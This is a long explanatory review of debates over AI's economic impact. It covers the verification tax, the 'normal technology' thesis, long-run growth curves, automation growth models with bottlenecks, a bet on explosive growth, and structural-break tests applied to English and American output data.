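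One of Hanson's readers felt that AI was improving at least five times faster than the internet had in the 1990s. Hanson replied that the rate that matters is how fast people use AI to change large parts of the economy. When another reader proposed a bet on unemployment and AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, he expected neither to go far outside its usual range.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, predicts that AI's effect on productivity will be small as well as slow to appear. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) compares it with the American boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when output per hour grew by about 3% a year. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find information, and they worked predictably. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong number, but it did the arithmetic correctly. AI produces the finished text,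 code or analysis, and its mistakes can look plausible, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check the output.

Frey calls this cost the "verification tax":

net time saved = time saved in producing a draft − time spent checking it

Suppose AI saves a lawyer eight hours of drafting. If checking the draft takes three hours, the lawyer gains five, but if it takes nine because the lawyer has to reconstruct the reasoning and look up every case, the lawyer loses an hour. As AI makes drafts nearly free, people's capacity to check results and take responsibility for them becomes the scarce input. Frey adds that firms may worsen this shortage by hiring fewer junior lawyers and analysts, who would otherwise have become the experts who can check the work.

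The evidence Frey cites suggests that the tax varies widely. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14% on average, with much larger gains for novices, in a job where answers are standardised and easy to judge. Experienced software developers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They used early-2025 tools that newer systems have long overtaken, so the trial is good evidence that checking can outweigh the gains, but weaker evidence that it still does for programmers. The tax should also shrink where AI makes fewer mistakes or a machine can test the result. It will probably last longest where the law requires a named person to answer for the outcome.

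A slow effect is hard to tell apart from a small one at first. The level effect worked out earlier, a 20% gain, would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth if it were spread over 40 years instead of 20. A gain of about 10% over 20 years would add roughly the same. Frey could therefore disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's eventual importance and still expect similar growth figures for the 2030s.

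### Whether AI could do the adapting itself

Factories took forty years to adapt to electricity because people had to redesign them around it. An AI system might do this kind of work itself, by studying a firm's procedures, writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, and teaching the staff to use it. If so, those forty years would be a poor guide to AI. Second Thoughts raises this possibility, and suggests that lightly regulated countries, or start-ups with no older organisation to change, might adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else.

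The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings, so theahura sees no reason to assume that any particular task is impossible for AI.

One of Hanson's readers also expected AI to do much of the reorganising. The reply was that AI systems "aren't remotely up to the task" and would not be soon. That answer depends on the limits of current systems, so better agents could make it obsolete.

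Narayanan and Kapoor's more durable reply is that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so no improvement in technical design can remove them. Better AI might find a promising drug in a day, but regulators would still require clinical trials that take years. In the magazine debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without hand-written rules, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real work.

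The reply is convincing for some bottlenecks but much less so for others. Intelligence cannot easily shorten the time it takes to see whether a drug harms patients, or to persuade a legislature to change a licensing rule. But reviewing code, redesigning a workflow and working out what customers want are skilled mental work. Most of Kapoor's examples from software companies are of this kind, so AI that could do such work reliably would remove many of the delays he describes.

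Some of the external limits on AI are also chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits are external and should be. Second Thoughts reduces their account to a prediction that there is no quick path to AI general enough to break with past technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge. Competition could weaken that choice if firms that removed human supervisors did better than those that kept them. Countries also differ in their ability to enforce it. A reader in Argentina commented on the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that the framework assumes capable regulators and working courts, which much of the world lacks.

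### How the position changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still maintained that nothing companies achieve in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

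The exception could matter soon. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. If Clark is right, the framework's stated conditions could stop holding within two years, long before anyone could check its decades-long forecast.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in AI itself. They contrast this view with two others. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, assume that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. Others recognise the obstacles but want to keep existing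 professions and institutions as they are.

Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions that slow AI down. For example, they ask whether computer simulation could replace part of drug testing and whether regulators could work differently. Their timescale is therefore less fixed by history than it first appears. If the delay comes partly from rules and organisations that people can change, successful reform would make AI spread faster than past technologies did. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

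### What the account rules out

A reader of the newsletter asked what could refute the framework if fast or slow diffusion and large or small harms can all count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly invite the question by calling their thesis "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological.

Slow diffusion cannot show that AI merely continues a trend, because a change can take a long time and still be different in kind. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), finds people adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But steam also spread slowly in the early decades of the modern epoch. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that slow adoption tells us about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting.

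The account does rule out a sudden transformation. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027. They answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. Mass unemployment or a leap in economic growth soon after a laboratory breakthrough would contradict them. In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan also accepted some earlier signs that would count against the idea of a speed limit or substantially change his views:

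- Skills that AI learns in games and simulations carry over to open-ended work in the real world.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- AI companies give their own systems broad authority, letting them lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

The essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says these predictions are already false or soon will be. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated how far AI can surpass people, but greater ability would not by itself make hospitals or courts adopt AI faster.

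Narayanan agreed with Cotra that companies will probably come to rely on AI so heavily that nobody could compete without it, but he expected this to take decades. He declined to predict what would happen once AI ran companies entirely, because people in the 1770s could not have foreseen electricity or computers. Twenty years of gradual change would therefore confirm the forecast of slow adoption but leave open whether a new epoch had begun.

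Narayanan and Kapoor predict that human judgement and organisations' capacity to change will remain scarce as AI improves, and will therefore limit production. The modern economy would still depend on people, though in a new form. If AI could adapt organisations itself, law and caution might still slow adoption at first, but firms that had finished reorganising would need very few people. Adoption could follow the same curve for years in either case. The difference would be in employment at the reorganised firms, where, under Narayanan and Kapoor's account, many people would still specify, check and supervise the work of machines.

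## The case that AI will begin a new epoch of faster growth

People who think AI will begin a new epoch expect it to take over specifying, checking and supervising as well, and expect growth to speed up by roughly as much as it did when farming economies became industrial ones. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, used that comparison to define "transformative AI". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report his definition as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

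The case for expecting such a transition is based on the very long history of growth and on the models economists use to explain ordinary growth. These models give very different results once machines can replace workers.

### Growth since the Stone Age

Robin Hanson expects AI's effects to arrive slowly, but he also made an early statistical argument that the economy could one day grow far faster. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. The economist Brad De Long had derived most of the series from population estimates, because consumption per person barely changed for most of history. Hanson treated this history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time, and estimated from the data how gradual each transition was. Three modes fitted the series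 with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If a new era brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson's methods gave several possible dates for this change, some already past when he wrote and the others between 2067 and 2120.

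These figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. A simple sum of four modes fitted the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but gave a next doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The three-mode version has also matched recent growth poorly. It implies growth of about 5.5% a year by 2020, when the industrial mode should have caught up with the older ones, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

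Hanson's curves do not explain why growth speeds up. The economist Michael Kremer had proposed a cause in 1993. More people have more ideas, better technology lets the land feed more people, and the larger population has more ideas still. If technology improves in proportion to the number of people, and population always rises to the limit that technology allows, then

growth rate of population = c · P

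where P is population and c is a constant. This is the accelerating case described earlier, in which the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Kremer found that it matched population estimates going back a million years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues drew a similar curve and jokingly predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, but the pattern broke long before it. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half, because richer families had fewer children. Extra output no longer produced extra people to have ideas. Machine researchers could restore the link between output and ideas, because a richer economy could build more of them, much as a better-fed one once raised more children.

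Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to world output since 10,000 BCE:

g = c · Y^B

Here Y is world output and g is its growth rate. Growth is steady if B is zero, but speeds up as the economy gets bigger if B is above zero. On Roodman's best-fitting line, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. He then added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. From a 2019 starting point, this version gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

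Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and that some neglected factor must eventually dominate. In one of his simulations, that factor is natural resources. The economy takes off, uses them up and collapses.

On Roodman's line, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from the trend. An explosion in growth driven by AI would then continue the longest trend in economic history, and the steady growth of recent decades would be the anomaly. On Hanson's curves, the same explosion would begin a new epoch. Roodman's own tests give some support to the idea of breaks between epochs. When he fitted his equation only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the equation predicts.

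### What the early data can support

Much of this data is close to guesswork. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined estimates based on archaeological remains. The best-grounded datasets gave weak evidence against smooth acceleration, and a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect a future growth explosion than Kremer's curve suggests.

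The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel's post, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. A 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would change the conclusion, and the true error could be larger. But Christiano argued that discarding these figures does not favour the view that growth came in separate jumps. A series of three modes needs more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve, and it is a poor fit to the more reliable data since 1500. He also suspected that people take jumps seriously mainly because of a folk belief that the two revolutions were sudden.

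Both agree that growth is much faster now than it was before 1500. The data cannot show whether it rose smoothly or in steps. A past step would not rule out another. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if the industrial era was a new growth mode, that would raise the question of whether a faster one could follow. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues, without relying on any curve, that another acceleration deserves some probability because growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands.

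The probability a forecaster assigns to a new epoch of faster growth depends on their starting beliefs. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that differences in these beliefs, rather than in beliefs about AI, may keep the two groups far apart. Someone who starts from 150 years of American growth at 2% will demand more evidence for 20% growth than someone who starts from ten thousand years of acceleration. But neither record shows whether AI would cause the next acceleration, so the claim that it would needs an explanation of how.

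### When machines can do all the work

Economists often describe production with a formula like this:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, and A measures how productively the economy uses them. In rich countries α is about 0.3. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only about 23%, because there are no extra workers to run the new machines.

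Now suppose that capital can do everything labour does. Extra machines no longer need extra workers, and the formula becomes

Y = A · K

Doubling the machines now doubles output. Each year the economy saves a share s of its output and invests it, while a fraction δ of its capital wears out. The growth rate is therefore

g = s · A − δ

In this economy, A is output per unit of capital. Rich countries have about three dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, so A is about a third. If people save 30% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.3 × ⅓ − 0.05, or 5%. For growth to reach 10%, the ratio of capital to output would have to fall to 2, and for 20%, to about 1.2. Complete automation with machines as expensive as today's capital would raise growth well above 2%, but would not make it explosive.

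If AI workers were cheap enough, they could produce explosive growth with no further technical progress, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). The paper defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. They calculate that if the economy saves 20% of output, each AI system that can replace a human worker would have to cost about $15,000 or less in computing and electricity.

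Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the actual cost was also about $15,000. It uses 2023 hardware prices and assumes that AI software matches the efficiency of the human brain, which they take to perform about 10^15 operations a second. A brain estimate ten times higher is also plausible, and would raise the cost to $150,000, making explosive growth look unlikely at those prices. But they estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so cheaper computing could offset a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. Their figure also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000. The calculation shows that explosive growth does not require strange assumptions, but the result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

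Saving matters as much as cost. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the difference between those two rates comes entirely from how saving responds to automation. Saving could rise if automation gives more income to wealthy owners who save much of it, or fall if people who expect to be rich spend more straight away.

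### When output also pays for research

In the formula g = s · A − δ, growth is fast but constant, because A does not change. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a permanently higher growth rate from two kinds of explosion, one in which the growth rate keeps rising without limit and another in which it rises so fast that output would become infinite by a definite date. In the final version of their review, they relate the difference to what AI lets capital do. Capital that can "self-replicate" usually speeds growth up, and capital that can also "self-improve" speeds it up further.

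Roodman illustrates the second effect with an economy that begins with one unit of every input and one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles the inputs and research doubles technology, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple both the inputs and technology, so output rises by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, to 36. Growth accelerates because the economy invests its additional output in better technology as well as in more machines.

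The example leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which Jones stressed. Erdil and Besiroglu include it in a model with two equations:

Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ / A^φ

R is research spending. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how well extra spending turns into progress when many researchers work at once. The exponent β measures the returns to capital. When β = 1, doubling capital doubles output, as before.

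Suppose research receives a fixed share of output. If output rises by 1%, research spending rises by 1%, and this eventually supports a rise in technology of λ/φ percent. Capital can also rise by 1%, which adds β percent to output. Growth therefore feeds on itself when

λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32 for the United States, based on a study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In today's economy β is about 0.3, so β and λ/φ add up to about 0.62, which is too low for investment and research to sustain growth without more people. If machines could do all human work, β would be close to 1 and the sum would be about 1.32. A 1% rise in output would then fund enough extra investment and research to eventually raise output by more than another 1%.

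This weakens an objection in FAI's *The limits to explosive growth*, which is that the formula Y = A · K is fragile because diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1. Once output also funds research, the exponent can fall to 0.68 before acceleration stops. The objection would be strong again if inputs that nobody can reproduce, such as land, mattered much more in production than they do now, or if ideas became harder to find faster than Bloom's estimates suggest.

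Acceleration can still take a long time. In the fully automated economy above, capital initially grows at 5% a year. If technology initially improves at 1% a year, λ is 1 and φ is a little over 3, output growth starts at about 6%, passes 10% after roughly 20 years and passes 20% after about 36. Explosive growth in this example is more than a generation away, even though machines do all the work from the start. AI workers that cost much less than today's capital would shorten or eliminate the delay.

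### When some tasks remain scarce

The calculations so far assume that machines can do everything. If a few tasks still need people, the result depends on how easily the economy can substitute abundant tasks for scarce ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 1 or more, enough of the abundant tasks can always make up for a shortage of the others, but when it is below 1, the scarce tasks act as bottlenecks.

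*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, describes a model in which automating 8% of tasks doubles growth and automating 13% makes it explosive. These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that σ is 1, which means no bottleneck can hold output back.

Suppose instead that σ is 0.5 and that AI makes tasks accounting for 30% of costs available in unlimited quantities. If all other inputs stay fixed, output is multiplied by

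(1 − 0.3)^(−σ/(1−σ)) = 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43

Output rises by 43% and then stops rising, even though part of the economy has become infinitely productive. Spread over 15 years, this level effect adds about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a more generous version, in which the people and machines that AI frees move to the tasks that are still scarce. In the same case, output roughly doubles, which adds almost 5 percentage points a year to growth over 15 years. The table compares the two versions and also shows results for a lower elasticity.

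| Share of tasks made unlimited | σ = 0.2, other inputs fixed | σ = 0.5, other inputs fixed | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +9% | +43% | +104% |
| 50% | +19% | +100% | +300% |
| 90% | +78% | tenfold | hundredfold |

A tenfold rise over 15 years needs average growth of 16.6% a year. Explosive growth is therefore still possible with bottlenecks, but unless substitution is easy, it requires automating nearly all tasks within a short time. Going from 50% to 90% of tasks automated contributes far more to growth than going from none to 50%.

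The disagreement also depends on the value of σ. Jones's illustration, in which replacing half of the economy's inputs raises output by only 19%, matches the middle row of the table with an elasticity of 0.2. Erdil and Besiroglu prefer estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, and think massive gains become unlikely only if σ is below about a third. But their estimates measure substitution between capital and labour as a whole. Firms can respond to cheap machines by giving them new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than individual tasks are. The lower elasticities that growth economists use for tasks are therefore plausible.

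With a low elasticity, even dramatic progress has little effect at first. An early version of the Jones and Tonetti paper estimated that automation would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. According to Princeton's notes (2026) on a talk about their work, infinite productivity in everything software does today would raise output by about 2%. In the same model, automating every task leads to infinite income in about two centuries. If people always have to perform some tasks, growth slows in the long run.

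The slow path partly reflects how fast the two economists expect machines to improve and spread. Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in their fastest scenario, where capital improves everywhere as quickly as computer chips have. Bayesian Investor also objects that their model fixes the list of tasks needed for production, while real firms can sometimes redesign a product to avoid the scarce task. Coey similarly complains that little in the model is specific to AI. The model's evidence comes from machines that each replaced people at particular jobs, and a system able to learn any job might not follow that pattern.

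These disagreements lead to very different forecasts. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with predictions of growth above 30% a year. They present GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI, in which growth surged more easily than they had expected.

### The other counterarguments

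Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs, the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, and people's preference for human-made goods. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Governments could limit the largest training runs, forbid unsupervised AI in courts and hospitals, or use copyright to restrict training data. But the restrictions would have to cover much of the world for decades, while the possible gains grew and the cost of building AI fell. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament eventually repealed them.

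The English case is better evidence that a country cannot keep a technology from its rivals than that it cannot slow the technology's use at home. Hospitals and courts can resist adopting a technology for much longer than a country can stop it from crossing the border, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that rules could create such lasting bottlenecks. They also concede that cheaper chips would not by themselves provide enough energy, land or factories.

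Another objection is that AI workers, unlike human workers, are not consumers. Doubling the human population might roughly double world output even if the average person became no richer. For AI workers to raise measured output, people must consume far more, or better, goods and services than they do now. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this makes explosive growth harder if AI does not speed up research, but they reply that rich people already consume many times more than the average person, so consumption could rise a lot with existing technology.

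Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries catching up with richer ones. These cases show that builders, ministries and households can cope with such speeds. But those countries could copy machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, while the leading economies would have to invent new ones. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, calculates that 20% annual growth would compress about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade. He doubts that growth models can be trusted so far outside the experience they were built to explain.

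Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn against confidence in that estimate.

### Five conditions and a bet

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept most of the theory but disagree about the timing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that AI capabilities are already exploding and that this can easily lead to explosive growth in a textbook model. They argue only that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. The forecasts they dispute include 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 30% or more within a decade from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner.

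They advise first estimating how rich people will be, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They suspect that most people who thought about it this way would choose much lower growth rates.

For double-digit growth to arrive so soon, they say, five things must all be true:

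- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of shifting their spending to human services, scarce materials or other goods that machines cannot fully produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the value created.
- Technology itself grows explosively because AI automates research.

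The second condition explains why bottlenecks can tighten as AI improves. If the price of legal drafting falls almost to zero, people soon have as much of it as they want. They spend the savings on things that are still expensive, such as houses in good locations or care from another person, and those things become a larger share of the economy. Further improvements in drafting then add little to total output.

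Requiring all five conditions to hold is probably too strict. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, sufficiently cheap AI workers produce growth of 30% a year with no technical progress, so explosive research is not essential. The table above also shows that automating 90% of tasks in 15 years could be enough. But these routes need machines that are very cheap or can do nearly every task, and a failure of demand or investment would block either route. The conditions are also linked, because AI that could automate all research could probably automate much else. Multiplying five separate probabilities is therefore misleading.

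Moll has put money on this view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 in August against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more before. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes a rebound from a recession, and the terms count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning.

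The bet is about how soon a surge comes, and neither outcome would settle whether AI begins a new epoch. A single year of 15% growth could be part of a large level effect. If growth followed the earlier research example, passing 10% after 20 years and 20% after 35, the side betting on a surge would lose even though growth eventually became explosive.

Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they do not offer it as a forecast. This is far slower than believers in a growth explosion expect, but if it lasted, it would contradict the view that AI merely keeps growth at 2%. The increase would still be much smaller than the tenfold rise that came with industry, and the extra growth might end once firms had finished automating.

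## Whether growth statistics show breaks

Growth of 4 to 5% a year would be faster than anything the United States has sustained since 1870, but booms and recessions could hide even a change of that size for several years. Economists use tests for structural breaks to look for lasting changes in growth. They have applied these tests to English records going back to the thirteenth century, to American productivity and to the supposed long waves of capitalism.

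### How a break test works

The basic test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares two descriptions of the same data. One uses a single average growth rate for the whole period. The other uses one average before a chosen date and another after it. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the researcher has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

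F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 2))

The test statistic is F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂/(n − 2)), where S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one average, S₂ is the sum with two, and n is the number of years. Suppose growth averages 1% for 50 years and 2% for the next 50, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 2 percentage points around each average. Then S₁ − S₂ is 25, the denominator is 4, and F is 6.25. If the true average had never changed, F would exceed 3.9 only about one time in 20, so by the usual standard this is a break. The same test can compare one straight line through the logarithm of output with two lines of different slopes.

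That threshold is correct only if the researcher picked the date before looking at the data. Trying every possible date and keeping the best one makes a good fit by chance more likely, so the threshold has to rise to between 8 and 9, and the break in the example no longer passes. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests for a break at an unknown date and methods for estimating that date among the major advances of the previous fifteen years. Applying them to American manufacturers of durable goods, Hansen found strong evidence that productivity growth changed sometime between 1992 and 1996.

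In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. A computer finds the best single date, then the best pair, then the best three, and the researcher tests whether each extra break improves the fit by more than chance would. The method requires a minimum number of years between breaks and at each end of the series, often 15% of the data. In a series from 1870 to 2025, that is about 23 years, so the search could not place a break later than about 2002. Any change that AI caused in the 2020s would fall outside its range.

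An earlier paper by Perron shows why the choice of date matters. Many economists in the 1980s thought American output behaved like a random walk, in which every shock changes the level of output permanently and there is no fixed trend to return to. Perron argued in 1989 that most of the standard American series did return to a trend, if one allowed for a fall in 1929 and a slowdown after the oil shock of 1973. Critics replied that his choice of dates was not independent of the data, because he already knew that output had changed then. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews estimated the dates from the data and raised the threshold for rejecting a random walk to account for this, and the evidence against a random walk became weaker.

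### England since the Middle Ages

The longest detailed growth records come from England, where Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity from wages and population. They started from the observation that when land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages:

w = φ − α·l + a

Here w, l and a are the logarithms of the real wage, the number of workers and productivity, and φ is a constant. The Black Death of 1348 makes it possible to estimate α, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a value of 0.70, so a 10% fall in the number of workers raised wages by roughly 7%. Any change in wages that is not explained by the number of workers then counts as a change in productivity.

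Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of workers would have earned more in 1630 than in 1300. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

Bouscasse and colleagues searched for the date of this first break between 1550 and 1800 and found 1600 the most likely. The date is fairly uncertain. In their simplest model, the probability that the break came before 1640 is 60%, and that it came before 1680, 73%. They set the second break at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, rather than searching for its date. Productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The 95% ranges for the last two rates,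 1 to 4% and 3 to 8%, overlap.

An increase in productivity growth from 2% to 5% per decade seems too small for the Industrial Revolution. The estimates are this low because they allow land to become less important as coal replaces wood and animal power. The exponent on land in the production formula falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. If the same model holds that exponent constant, productivity growth after 1800 is 16% per decade. Growth sped up in both versions, but the preferred one attributes much of the increase to a change in what limited production. The Industrial Revolution therefore scores high on that criterion for a new epoch partly because it scores lower on productivity growth, and the split between the two depends on the model.

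Breaks in output per person fall on different dates. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted connected straight lines to annual estimates from 1270 to 1913 and found almost no growth until 1663, fast growth until 1707, slower growth until 1822 and growth of just over 1% a year after that. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives averages over longer periods and describes even the growth of 1700 to 1870 as "not particularly fast".

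| Source | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bouscasse and colleagues | Productivity | 0% before 1600; 0.2% from 1600 to 1800; 0.5% from 1810 to 1860 |
| Crafts and Mills | Output per person | 0.03% to 1663; 0.84% to 1707; 0.27% to 1822; 1.03% to 1913 |
| Broadberry | Output per person | 0.13% from 1086 to 1700; 0.48% from 1700 to 1870 |

Crafts and Mills also estimate that the Black Death raised output per person by 36% within a few years, because far fewer people shared the same land. The effect was almost entirely on the level of output per person, which then grew at 0.03% a year, the same rate as before.

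Crafts and Mills chose their break dates by eye, guided by the account that accompanied the data, and checked that nearby dates did not fit better. Perron's critics had warned about this practice. A rival study, which allowed exactly two breaks and extended the data to 2011, put them at 1582 and 1853. The dates also depend on the measure of output. For total output, which includes the effect of a growing population, Crafts and Mills put the industrial break at 1781, four decades before the one in output per person.

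Leaving breaks out can also mislead a researcher into concluding that output has no stable trend. When Crafts and Mills treated everything after 1663 as a single trend, a standard test could not distinguish the series from a random walk. With breaks at 1707 and 1822, the same test showed output returning to its trend after each shock.

David Greasley and Les Oxley argued in 1994 that the Industrial Revolution was a distinct "macroeconomic epoch" because shocks to industrial output were permanent between 1780 and 1851 and temporary at other times. Crafts and Mills reject this criterion. They think the mark of the Industrial Revolution is a large rise in trend growth, and they find that industrial output followed a smooth curve in which growth peaked at about 3% a year in 1842 and then declined.

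The English evidence strongly supports a change from almost no growth to lasting growth of about 1% a year, but not a single date for that change. Growth rose in the seventeenth century, fell after 1707 and rose again more than a century later, so an economist with good statistics in 1750 could reasonably have concluded that the acceleration was over.

### What a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would look like

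In July 2026, Matt Clancy argued that a modern repeat of the Industrial Revolution would be much less dramatic than people expect if we scale it by the year-to-year variation in growth. Pre-industrial output swung widely from year to year, and the rise in average growth was small compared with those swings. A rise of the same size relative to modern variation would take growth to about 2.8% a year.

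The figures from Crafts and Mills allow a rough version of this scaling. The break in 1822 added 0.76 percentage points to annual growth. Their model's typical error in predicting one year's output is about 5.5%, so the rise was about 0.14 times that error. If American growth now varies by 2 points, the equivalent rise is about 0.3 points, which would take growth to only 2.3%. A longer American period that included the Great Depression would have more variation and give a higher figure.

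Other ways of repeating the same event give much larger numbers. Growth rose almost fourfold in 1822, and the same proportional rise from 2% would bring it to nearly 8%. The tenfold rise that Kuznets described would bring it to 20%. Clancy's measure is a good guide to how noticeable the change would have been to people living through it, but a poor guide to its long-run effect. Output per person doubles in about 257 years at 0.27% annual growth and in about 67 years at 1.03%, and year-to-year variation does not change that difference. The argument is strongest as a warning against using history to predict growth of 20 or 30% from another industrial revolution.

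### The straight American line

American output per person has no comparable break after 1870. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, a November 2026 essay, Halperin calls the 2% growth that Jones also described "shockingly steady". Even electricity and computers leave no visible bend in the chart.

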